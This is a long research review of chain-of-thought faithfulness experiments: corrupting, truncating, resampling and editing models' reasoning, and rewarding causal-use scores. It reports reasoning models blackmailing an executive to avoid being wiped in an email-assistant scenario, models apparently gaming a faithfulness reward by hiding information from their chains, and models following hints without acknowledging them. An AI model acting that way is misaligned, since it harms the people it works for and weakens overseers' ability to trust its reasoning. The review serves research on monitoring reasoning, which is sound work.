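Ye and colleagues tested three models on 100 examples per task. On GSM8K, the average scores were 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with made-up words, they were 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5. Gemma answered 99% of these puzzles correctly, and it favored the right answer by a wider margin when the chain was damaged and cut short. Ye and colleagues call this "anti-faithful", though the finding is about whether the chain causally affects the answer rather than whether it is faithful.

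The Gemma result on GSM8K is especially useful because Jia and Mu tested the same model on the same benchmark. Gemma lost 61.5% of its margin on average when forced to answer at once, but gave a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time when allowed to continue freely. The two experiments used different questions and edits, but most likely the damage did affect Gemma, which then corrected it while writing. This is another reason not to treat Gemma's recovery as proof that it ignored the chain.

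The score has three weaknesses. The damaged chain contains a mistake and also ends early, so a fall in confidence combines the effect of the mistake with that of the missing steps. Cutting the clean chain at the same point would remove this problem. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score is also ambiguous, because the steps before the damage may already have been enough to determine the answer. Finally, for longer answers the score uses only the first token. If a model splits numbers into digits, 81 and 83 both begin with 8, so the score would miss the difference that the pen test is meant to detect.

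Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through a chain, after which further steps have little or negative effect. They place it at the step where damage lowers confidence most. In their table, it ranges from step 5 of 8 to the last of 16 steps, which does not support a common horizon.

### A driving model that follows the replaced chain

Models do not always recover. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested a model from the carmaker Li Auto that takes camera images, writes a chain and then issues a driving command. For navigation in underground car parks, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.14%. When they kept the images the same but replaced every chain with one fixed text, which described a right-turn exit sign and concluded that the car should turn right, the score fell to 11.84%.

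In a second test, Lin and colleagues kept the model's own description of each scene but swapped the directions, so that "turn left" became "turn right". The score was 16.80%. The model followed the swapped directions even when the image and the rest of the chain contradicted them.

Models of this kind can choose a direction from the image alone, so difficulty does not explain why they follow the chain when it comes first. A version trained without chains scored 73.49%, slightly better than the version that wrote them. Another version, trained to write the chain either before or after the decision, scored 74.04% when it decided first.

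The driving model has little chance to recover because the command it writes after the chain averages only three tokens, while the reasoning models had thousands of tokens in which to correct a mistake. It was also trained on chains paired with matching commands. Replacing the chain did much less harm when the same model had to produce a path instead, raising the average distance from the correct path from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

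Lin and colleagues argue that the swapped directions rule out simple copying of words, and that the model follows the chain's conclusion. But the chain states that conclusion as a command, and the swap changed the words of that command. A model that ignored the earlier reasoning and copied the stated direction would show the same collapse.

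## When the score reflects a stated answer or training on the test

A model can seem to depend on its reasoning when it only copies the answer stated at the end, as the driving model in the previous section may have done. A high score can also come from training that rewarded the model for the score itself. In both cases the text affects the answer, but this is poor evidence that the model works through the written steps.

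### The answer line

Reference solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 81". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia measured how much of the effect of damaging a chain comes from this line. Garcia split each chain into thirds and damaged every usable step in one third by adding one to numbers and swapping operators. Damage to the last third could therefore turn "The answer is 81" into "The answer is 82". The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B after it read the chain.

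| Chains | Undamaged | First third damaged | Middle third damaged | Last third damaged | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line (100 problems) | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% | 6% |
| Without it (300 problems) | 96% | 94% | 90% | 92% | 6% |

Damage to the last third of the chain causes a drop of 76 points when the answer line is present, but only 4 points when it is removed. An experimenter who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that the model's answer depends almost entirely on the last steps. Garcia describes the comparison as matched on 300 problems, although the detailed results printed for chains with the line come from 100. The gap between 76 and 4 points is so large that the difference in sample size hardly matters.

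The second row also shows that the model uses the chain. It answers 6% of the problems from the question alone and 96% with a chain that has no answer line. Damaging any one third of that chain lowers the score by at most 6 points, so the question and the other two thirds must usually be enough. The result shows that the answer line caused the sensitivity at the end, not that the model ignores the earlier steps.

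A step matters more when later text doesn't repeat its content. Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose early steps define the quantities and whose last steps don't restate the answer. On these problems, damaging the first third of the reasoning cut the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, from 80% to 3%, while damaging the last third cut it only to 70%.

Removing the answer line can itself lower accuracy, even on undamaged chains. Garcia first replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation". Qwen 2.5-7B then wrote a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers, and its accuracy on undamaged chains was 6%. A more neutral sentence raised this to 27%, still below the 61% the model scored with the answer line. Each version of the chain therefore needs its own undamaged baseline. On the 76 problems that the 7B model solved with either version, damage to the last third lowered accuracy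 by 97 points with the answer line and 11 without it.

### Correct steps with a wrong answer

A stricter test sets the steps against the answer line. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B four kinds of chain for 300 problems, with these accuracies:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Damaged steps | 95% | 2% |

A right answer line almost completely made up for damaged steps. Garcia concludes that the quality of the steps matters far less than the answer line, and estimates the effect of step quality at 1 to 5 points across two models. That estimate comes from chains with a right answer line, where accuracy was already near 100%. When the line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40%. The model used both the steps and the line, and usually followed the line when they disagreed.

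In a larger run of 500 problems, the 3B model gave the wrong answer stated in the last line 63% of the time. The rate was lower in larger Qwen 2.5 models tested with the same format on 100 problems each, at 59% for 7B, 6% for 14B and 1% for 32B. Garcia also reports 100% for the 7B model, but that run used a stronger closing statement and ignored minus signs when comparing answers. With exact matching, the rate in that run was 30%, although the model never gave the right answer under either rule.

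Size is only part of the explanation, because other models with 14 billion parameters followed the wrong line far more often than Qwen 2.5 did. Phi-4 followed it 30% of the time, and Qwen3-14B 48% of the time with the stronger statement. The 32B model could answer 30% of the problems without a chain, which might have protected it on those. On the rest, it followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time, so it must have used the steps to reject the stated answer.

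The position of the wrong answer matters as much as its content. When Garcia moved it from the end of the chain to a heading before the question, the rate at which the 7B model followed it fell from 59% to 2%. The 3B model also followed a wrong line added to its own correct chains in 69% of 147 cases, so unfamiliar text can't be the main reason the models follow wrong answers.

### Stopping after each step

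The experiments so far gave the model a finished chain. To see when the answer becomes available, Garcia also forced answers after partial chains. In one test, Qwen 2.5 wrote a chain for each of 200 problems, and Garcia forced an answer after each step. In the other, the partial chains came from 100 chains known to be correct. The table shows how often the forced answer was right.

| Text before the forced answer | Own chain, 3B | Own chain, 7B | Known-correct chain |
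|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| One step | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Two steps | 14% | 8% | 27% |
| Three steps | 27% | 14% | 53% |
| Four steps | 24% | 16% | 77% |
| Whole chain | 56% | 49% | 99% |

The 3B model ended with about 112 right answers but could give only about four of them after one step, which is less than 4% (95% interval 1.4% to 8.8%). The share for the 7B model was 4.1%. If these models had settled on the right answer before they began to write, they should often have been able to give it after the first step, so the low shares are good evidence against early commitment on these problems.

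A forced answer may not reveal what the model has already worked out, as the wide differences between cues in earlier experiments suggest. The test also counts only right answers, so it misses cases where the model settled early on a wrong one. Comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer, as Lanham and colleagues did, avoids the second problem. The readout may also have been faulty, since the 7B model scored lower than the 3B model on complete chains.

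The steeper climb with known-correct chains shows that each added step made the right answer easier to reach. It doesn't show that the model followed the argument, because later prefixes leave less work to do and more of them already contain the answer. The jump from 77% to 99% could come largely from chains that state their answer only at the end. An experimenter can separate these effects by marking where each chain first gives the answer and plotting the prefixes before that point separately. *Reasoning that Travels* describes how to find that point. For competition problems with whole-number answers, a program searches for the right number standing alone. For other tasks, a second language model finds the first passage that states the complete answer, and the researchers checked 50 examples from each of those datasets by hand.

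Garcia's result can't be assumed to hold for a large model, or even for the same model on easier questions. *Reasoning Theater* tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of questions from many subjects, their forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain. On the harder GPQA Diamond, forced answers began near chance and improved gradually. *Reasoning Theater* also used probes, simple classifiers trained to read the answer from a model's internal states. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probes showed that larger models held more information about the final answer early in the chain on MMLU-Redux.

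### Three checks before interpreting the damage

Garcia proposes three checks for any study that damages chains:

1. Compare accuracy with the chain and accuracy from the question alone. If the difference isn't significant, don't interpret the effect of damage.
2. Record where the chain states its final answer.
3. Damage the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

Garcia also recommends repeating the third check with the answer line removed. If a different part is then the most sensitive, the original result came from where the answer was placed.

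Removing that line may not be enough. In the pen problem, the full chain is "12 × 8 = 96", "96 − 15 = 81" and "The answer is 81", so the second step still states 81 after the last line is removed. The table shows which answer to expect from a model that copies the last number, one that calculates from the earlier steps, and one that solves the problem from the question.

| Chain the model reads | Copies the last number | Calculates from earlier steps | Uses only the question |
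|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 15 = 81; The answer is 82 | 82 | 81 | 81 |
| 12 × 8 = 98; 96 − 15 = 81; The answer is 81 | 81 | 83 | 81 |
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 15 = 82 | 82 | 81 | 81 |
| 12 × 8 = 98; 96 − 15 = 81 | 81 | 83 | 81 |
| 12 × 8 = 98 | 98 | 83 | 81 |

Each behaviour leads to a different answer only in the last chain, which has the ordinary inserted mistake but ends right after the altered step. In the other chains, at least two behaviours lead to 81, so the experimenter needs the question-only result to judge how likely the model was to reach 81 without the chain.

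The first check is stricter than it needs to be. A model that always solves the pen problem from the question alone fails it, even if it answers 83 after "12 × 8 = 98", which shows that it used the altered step.

### Rewarding the score

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer. Some researchers have added a score for causal use to the reward, hoping to make models rely on their written reasoning.

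The first results looked promising. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on puzzles and measured how much the written reasoning mattered by cutting chains short. Their score is

score = average over all cuts of JS(*p* after the cut chain, *p* after the whole chain),

where *p* is the probability of the model's final answer, and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. When they rewarded only right answers, the score of a three-billion-parameter model fell on 19 of 40 tasks. When they added the score to the reward, it rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. Another model also became better at working out the answer from the chain without seeing the question. That is the more convincing improvement, because this reward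 didn't directly pay for it.

However, the score is high whenever the model can't give its answer until late in the chain. A model therefore gets the same reward whether it writes steps that it needs or writes nothing useful until "The answer is 81".

In October 2026, a different group, Yu, Chen and colleagues, found signs in *CRoS* that models exploit this. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on two kinds of puzzle. They rewarded every version for right answers and also gave most versions a score for causal use. The early-answering score was the share of cuts to the reasoning that changed the answer, and the inserted-mistake score was the share of inserted mistakes that changed it. They then tested the models on five other kinds of puzzle.

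| Added reward | Average chain, in tokens | Informative steps | Chains that derive the answer | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 | 52% | | 41.8% |
| Early answering | 350 | 41% | 27% | 34.2% |
| Score from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues | 316 | 31% | 30% | 34.2% |
| Inserted mistakes | 754 | | | 43.0% |
| Scrambled chains | 1,762 | 54% | 74% | 46.8% |

Training with the two rewards based on cutting produced chains less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary training. The shorter chains also contained a smaller share of informative steps, as rated by a language model, and most never derived their answer. These results would be expected if the models had learned to keep useful information out of the text that the test leaves in place.

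By contrast, a model earns the inserted-mistake reward by following mistakes, which gives it a reason to stop checking its work. On Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. The share of chains with self-correction fell from 18% to 12%, but this is weaker evidence, because Yu, Chen and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "actually", and a chain that is 60% shorter has less room for them. Per thousand tokens, chains with such words were more common after the inserted-mistake reward.

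These findings partly fit with the earlier ones. Rewarding the score from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues lowered accuracy on the two kinds of training puzzle by only 2 points compared with ordinary training, and most of the loss was on new puzzles. The loss also depended on the training material. When Yu, Chen and colleagues trained on one kind of puzzle alone, accuracy on new puzzles was higher with the same score (43.4%) than with ordinary training (39.2%).

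### Scrambling the steps instead

Yu, Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to how the tests damage the chain. Cutting a chain removes information and inserting a mistake adds false information, so a model can raise its score by changing what the chain contains. To show this, they added one sentence that gave away the answer and varied its position. The early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, and the inserted-mistake score from 0.36 to 0.54, although the original steps were the same. As in the answer-line problem, a chain that states its answer early lets the model copy that answer at every later cut.

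Their alternative keeps every line of the chain and changes the order:

score = log-probability of the answer after the original chain − average log-probability after scrambled chains.

They use two scrambled versions of each chain and skip chains with fewer than four steps. A frozen copy of the model from before training computes the probabilities, so the score measures how much the order of the steps affects that copy's probabilities. The effect on the trained model may differ.

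With the added sentence, the new score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12. Yu, Chen and colleagues call it relatively stable, but it is on a different scale from the inserted-mistake score. Its highest value is 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.5 times for the inserted-mistake score, so it isn't steadier in relative terms. Scrambling also tends to move an answer line away from the end of the chain. Garcia's results show that a stated answer affects small models much less when it isn't at the end, so the score could rise even if the order of the reasoning made no difference.

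The new reward avoided the worst side effects. Chains stayed nearly as long as in ordinary training, and 74% of steps on Countdown still tried out calculations. The gain in accuracy is less certain, since it was 5 points on 500 new problems but only 1.3 points on 2,500 problems of the same kinds.

They also gave the models hints that pointed to wrong answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time after training with the scrambled-chain reward and 18.8% after ordinary training. But the model trained with that reward also switched more often, 21.8% of the time compared with 13.9%. If both sets of figures cover the same cases, it followed a hint without acknowledging it about 14% of the time, compared with 11% after ordinary training.

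### When the reward has no effect

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tried a similar reward on a different task, in which Qwen3-8B read a conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. A correct decision received a 30% bonus if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. After training, the model's decisions depended no more on the content of its reasoning than before.

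As a control, Mendi and Bent replaced the missing part of a chain with neutral filler of the same length, which changed even more decisions than cutting it. Without any reasoning, this model chose to speak in nearly every case, including 98.9% of those where it should have stayed silent. Disturbing the reasoning pushed it back towards speaking, so a model could get the bonus without using the content of its reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning did bring decisions closer to the original ones, which is evidence that content had a modest effect.

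The failure may also have a simpler cause. The training method relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. In the original set-up, all the attempts in about 15 of every 16 groups earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from.

Mendi and Bent also repeated training from different random starting points and found larger differences between runs with the same reward than between rewards. The small accuracy gains in the scrambled-chain study may therefore reflect chance, since it gives a single figure for each reward. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) change how the model learns from each attempt, rather than rewarding a score, so that answers draw more on the chain.

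If a developer rewarded a model for one of these scores, testers should damage its reasoning in a different way than the training did. They can then compare its chain length and share of informative steps with those of a version trained only on right answers, to see whether raising the score made the reasoning worse.

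## How the intervention changes the model's reasoning

A forced decoding test can change how a model reasons even when the model's parameters stay the same. Training on a test score can also change it. If the model reacts to a forced prefix as unfamiliar text, the result partly reflects that reaction rather than how the model ordinarily uses its written steps.

### Why a model can react to forced text

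When an experimenter puts a model's own unedited prefix back after the same question, nothing marks the text as forced.

Off-policy text can cause problems because the model would not plausibly have written it at that point. The model computes a probability for each token before reading it, so its internal states can reflect that the text was unlikely. The text may also differ from the model's usual style, or contradict the question or an earlier step. On-policy text, which the model could plausibly have written there, is less likely to cause these problems.

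| Prefix | How it can differ from what the model would have written | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text, unedited | Rounding only, if the question and template are the same | Lowest |
| The model's own text, resampled | The experimenter may have kept an unusual sample | Low |
| Another model's text | Style, habits and plan | Higher |
| Hand-edited text | Wording, and contradictions with the surrounding text | Highest |

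This ranking is a rule of thumb. Changing one digit may disturb a model less than inserting a page written in another model's style. A model's own text also becomes off-policy when its context changes, for example when an experimenter moves a sentence into a different chain, or moves a whole chain from a prompt with a hint to one without.

### Resampling a sentence

Resampling lets an experimenter change a chain without writing any of the new text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to estimate how much each sentence affects the final answer. They tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one chain that reached the correct answer and one that reached an incorrect answer. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

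To measure the importance of a sentence S:

1. Keep everything before S, and let the model write a new sentence and the rest of the chain. Do this 100 times.
2. Keep everything up to and including S, and let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first group, drop the runs whose new sentence means much the same as S. A separate program scores the similarity of the two sentences, and they count as different if the score is below the median for the dataset.
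4. Compare the final answers of the two groups.

The comparison is

importance(S) = D(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with S),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(answer) × ln(*p*(answer) ÷ *q*(answer)).

Suppose S is the sentence "First find how many pens there were" in the pen problem. With S, 90 of 100 runs end in the answer 81 and 10 end in 96. With a different sentence in its place, 60% end in 81 and 40% in 96. The importance of S is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.31.

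The score is never negative, so the experimenter has to compare the success rates, 90% and 60%, to tell whether a sentence helped or harmed. Even if S had no effect, chance differences between two groups of 100 runs would give a score of about 0.01 on average when there are two possible answers. The score is infinite if an answer occurs in the first group but never in the second, so the experimenter needs a small correction for zero counts.

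Bogdan and colleagues also measured each sentence's importance by forcing the model to answer just before and just after it, then comparing the answers. Calculations changed the forced answers most, while sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt had the largest effects under resampling. The researchers explain that an earlier plan may already have made a calculation almost inevitable.

Resampling assigns a low importance score to a step that the model would write again, such as "12 × 8 = 96", even if the model uses the written 96 when it subtracts. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the step.

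### Removed content that comes back

The filter in the third step checks only the replacement sentence. If the model restates the removed idea two sentences later, the run still counts as lacking that idea, which makes the idea look less important than it is.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by removing the idea repeatedly. They resampled from the target sentence, S, searched the new text for the closest match to S, and resampled again from that match if it was too similar. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. They then recomputed importance using only runs in which nothing similar to S appeared anywhere after the cut.

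The researchers tried this on a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. They collected 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important under the original importance score, but sentences that set out a plan stood out under the stricter one. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and scored only 0.001 to 0.003.

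The stricter score also has a weakness, because it filters runs by what happened after the intervention. If a run never again contains anything like "threaten to expose the affair", the model probably didn't blackmail anyone in that run. The filter therefore accounts for some of the high importance score for plans. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, since the filter would tend to raise it.

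### Edited and resampled sentences compared

Macar and colleagues also tested directly whether hand-edited text has the same effect as text the model writes itself. They used the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. At the five most important points in each chain, they inserted a sentence that might deter the model, such as one expressing doubt or an ethical concern.

The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's other chains. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate many next sentences at that exact point and kept those with the intended meaning.

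Sentences from all three off-policy sources changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing only slightly. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. An experimenter who used only handwritten sentences would have concluded that expressing doubt hardly matters.

The researchers also classified the text immediately around each insertion, and did the same for mathematics problems. The table leaves out a third category, in which the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

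| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| From the same model's other chains | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones did, so most of the difference between their effects on the final decision must have arisen later, probably because the model returned to its earlier plan. An experimenter who checks only the next few words would miss this.

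On the mathematics problems, handwritten sentences had an immediate effect more often than resampled ones did. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. So the finding that off-policy edits are weak applies to decisions in two scenarios and may not hold for arithmetic.

The handwritten and resampled sentences may also have differed in how specific they were. The handwritten example "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere, while the resampled example "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it. Some of the advantage of resampling may come from this difference.

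In a further test, the researchers had an AI agent compose sentences by using the model's own token probabilities to choose probable words, but these sentences still had weaker effects than resampled ones. Checking that an edit is not too improbable, as Ye and colleagues did for their damaged steps, is therefore a useful precaution, but it does not guarantee that the model will respond to the edit as it would to its own text.

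### More certain after its own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a measurable difference between how models continue their own text and how they continue text from other models. They measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p*(token) × ln *p*(token).

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers, and every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own.

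The average difference was between 0.1 and 0.4 in the largest models and essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters. It was also absent in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, so the later training that turns a model into an assistant seems to produce it.

One reason the intervention changes the model's reasoning is that the forced text is surprising. When G. and Lindsey added a single unlikely token to a text, the model's entropy at the next position rose. Moving the model's internal states towards a pattern associated with surprising input had the same effect. This is good evidence that reading unlikely text makes a model less certain of what comes next.

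A prefix can also conflict with what the model was about to write. A chat model asked to think of a food and describe it usually settles on one food before its first word. The researchers forced the opening "Haggis is" after this open request and after a request to describe haggis. Entropy was higher after the open request in all eight subjects they tried. In the base model it was lower, which makes it less likely that the chat model's result arose simply because open requests lead to less predictable text.

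In forced decoding, a prefix without any mistakes can still lower the success rate by making the model less certain. A less certain model samples unlikely tokens more often, and some of them will be errors. G. and Lindsey's conclusion that a model's behaviour after a prefill is not its natural behaviour is right for off-policy prefixes, but shouldn't be extended to a model's own unedited text in its original context. Their experiments used ordinary chat answers, so they don't show how large the effect is in long reasoning chains.

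### When the model can tell

Some models can also report that text was inserted. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless questions of taste, such as a choice between indie and blockbuster games. They kept the questions on which a model made the same choice in all seven wordings, leaving 652 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They then forced the model's reasoning to begin with text that leaned towards the other option and stopped mid-sentence.

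The study measures two things. Resistance means that the model's final choice doesn't follow the inserted reasoning. Detection means that, when asked afterwards, the model says that some of its earlier text was not its own. To allow for false alarms, the researchers report

balanced accuracy = (share of altered texts flagged + share of unaltered texts accepted) ÷ 2.

Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the time and had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% in detecting altered passages. A model that always gave the same reply would score 50%. Opus 4.5 never flagged unaltered text, so it must have flagged about 35% of the altered passages. When the researchers let it reason before judging, its balanced accuracy rose to 96%.

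Wang and colleagues switched reasoning off and put these passages in an imitation thinking block in the visible reply, because commercial models such as Opus 4.5 don't let outsiders write in the real reasoning section. In 97% of its explanations for flagging a passage, Opus cited an odd structure, mostly the visible thinking tag. The tag can't fully explain the flags, because printed unaltered replies have one too and Opus flagged none of them. Still, the 67.6% figure may not apply to a real reasoning section.

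Detection and resistance were almost unrelated across models and types of alteration, with a correlation of 0.08. The results for Opus's altered thinking in this table show how one can occur without the other. Wang and colleagues report the 11% and 25%, and the other two figures can be calculated from the totals.

| | Resisted the inserted reasoning | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Said that text was inserted | 24% | 11% |
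| Said that all the text was its own | 25% | 40% |

About half of the resistance occurred in runs where Opus did not flag the text, but Opus resisted more often when it did flag it, in nearly 70% of those runs compared with just under 40% of the others. The correlation of 0.08 compares average rates between models and conditions, so it could be low even if resistance and detection are linked within one model. Resisting could also make the model more likely to flag the text, because it judged the text after it had answered. For example, answering "indie games" after a passage that favours blockbusters gives the model a reason to suspect the passage.

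When another model reworded the inserted text, the odds that Opus flagged it rose almost fivefold. Rewording barely changed resistance across the models once the researchers accounted for which option the text favoured. Resistance depended far more on whether the text argued against the model's preference. Models therefore seem to resist the text mainly because it conflicts with their preferences, and they can do so without identifying it as foreign.

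G. and Lindsey's results suggest the same thing. They got Llama-3.1-70B to report that text had been prefilled, then replaced the stored states for the user's request with states from a request that matched the text. The model stopped reporting the prefill, even when they replaced the states only after it had written the answer. The part of the replacement that caused this lay outside the internal patterns they had linked to surprise and entropy. So one mechanism can make a model less certain after text it didn't write, while another lets it report that text.

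*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models could detect edits to their chains of thought, both during and after reasoning. The models detected edits with only very modest accuracy and struggled to identify what had changed. They were about as good at detecting changes to other models' chains as to their own, which suggests that familiarity with their own writing helped little.

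A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a reasoning model will notice an edit, or that an unreported edit had no side effects.

### An edited number in an addition

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, looked for such side effects inside a model. The team at Brown University had GPT-OSS-20B add two three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the chain splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5 and continues:

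111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546.

The researchers changed one number in the model's written reasoning and checked the next result. For example, if the model uses the second 511, changing it to 611 should make the model write 641 instead of 541. They did this at five steps in each of 256 additions. The model wrote the result that matched the edit 39.3% of the time on average, but only 21.1% of the time for the step in the example.

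The low figure might suggest that the model mostly ignores its written sums. But the edited chain says 511 in one place and 611 in the next. An appendix shows what happened when the researchers changed either copy or both:

| Number changed | Next sum follows the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When both copies agreed, the model always followed them, even though the chain then contained the false statement 111 + 400 = 611. The result was similar at the end of the chain, where the total appears twice more before the model replies to the user. Changing only the last copy never changed the reply, but changing both changed it 99.2% of the time. The model clearly uses these numbers, and the 39.3% mostly reflects how it handles a chain that contradicts itself.

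Kang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from one of the final steps, "541 + 5 = 546". When they changed the 546, the model still wrote the original total in the next sentence about half the time. They infer that in those cases the model had already determined the answer independently of the chain. But the chain still contained 541 + 5, so the model could have calculated 546 from that.

### Four ways of continuing

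In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues changed a number in the chain and let the model write the rest. Two people labelled 60 continuations, and a language model labelled all 3,072.

| Continuation | What the model does | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the mistake and repairs it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow through | Carries the mistake to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
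| Recovery | Adds an unusual step that cancels the mistake | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Carries the mistake through the sums, then states the right answer | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The first two are self-correction and error propagation. Kang and colleagues regard the other two as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had.

When a model overrides damaged reasoning and gives the correct answer, this is good evidence that it has another way to reach that answer. In one example, the written reasoning for adding 148 and 753 contained a damaged step and reached 601. The model then gave the correct sum, 901, which can't have come from the damaged reasoning.

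Recovery is weaker evidence that the model is justifying an answer it already has. When the researchers forced the model to begin splitting 175 with a 500, it wrote 252 + 500 − 325 and reached the right total, 427. The model could do this without having the total in advance, because 500 − 325 equals 175, so the example doesn't show that it was justifying an answer it already had.

The percentages are also less certain than they look. The 60 human-labelled continuations came from only five additions, each edited in 12 places. The researchers adjusted the language model's instructions until it matched the human labels on 57 of those 60, so the match doesn't show how accurately it labelled the other continuations.

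### Changing the number after the early layers

The next two experiments test where the edit changes the computation. Editing the text changes the input to the model's first layer, so the conflict between 511 and 611 can affect every layer.

Kang and colleagues instead left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal state for the second 511 at one layer. They took the replacement from a different addition, in which 611 was the correct number at that point. The model mostly wrote 641 when the layer was in the middle of the model, roughly 5 to 19, and mostly wrote the original 541 when it was an earlier or later layer.

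The paper concludes that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then relies less on the edited number. Replacing the state at a later layer avoids this check because the new state comes from a consistent chain. By the last layers, however, the model has already passed on the information it needs for the next sum, so a change there comes too late to affect it.

The pattern fits their account but has another possible explanation. A middle-layer state may hold more than the number itself. If the model had already begun computing 641 while reading 611 in the other addition, the replacement would also copy that result. The model would then write 641 more often even if the early layers made no check.

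### Holding attention in place

The second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the edited text and controlling the model's attention to change which parts of the text it uses. Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns on 20 other addition problems, once with unedited chains and once with edited ones. They then imposed those patterns on the 256 edited chains.

| Attention during the edited run | Next sum follows the edit |
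|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from edited chains | 14.7% |
| Copied from unedited chains | 73.3% |

The middle row controls for the possibility that fixing attention could disrupt the model regardless of the pattern. Fixing attention to a pattern from edited chains did not increase how often the model followed the edit, so the rise to 73.3% depends on using the pattern from unedited chains. This is the study's best evidence that the edit itself makes the model rely less on the edited number.

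This result is for one step, and the results at other steps were less clear. At the first addition, the model produced apparently random numbers when its attention was fixed to the pattern from edited chains. When the model had to repeat the total, it followed the edit less often with either fixed pattern than with free attention. Kang and colleagues suggest that fixing attention damages some of the computation, and that the model has more sources from which to recover the original total.

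One experiment looked for an internal signal that marks edited numbers. Subtracting a pattern that other researchers had linked to doubt raised the rate at which the model followed the edited number from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random patterns made no meaningful difference. However, the average difference between the model's internal states with and without an edit hardly resembled the doubt pattern. The experiment shows that doubt can affect how much the model relies on a number, but not that edits normally work by causing doubt.

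### How far the standard chains limit the result

Kang and colleagues made the 256 chains from one template, which they based on chains the model often produces, and changed only the numbers. The template kept each step in the same place in every chain, which the attention experiment required. Because the model did not generate the chains itself, even the unedited ones were partly off-policy.

The model's real chains vary. In one printed example, the model adds 200 and then 14 instead of treating each digit separately. In another, it checks its result before giving the answer. The template repeats each sum at the start of the next step, and these two copies conflict after an edit. A chain without this repetition might give a quite different result.

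This objection weakens the 39.3% average more than it weakens the comparison between attention patterns. All three conditions used the same template and edits, so the template alone can't explain why the rates differed. But the experiment can't show how often the model uses its sums in reasoning it writes freely.

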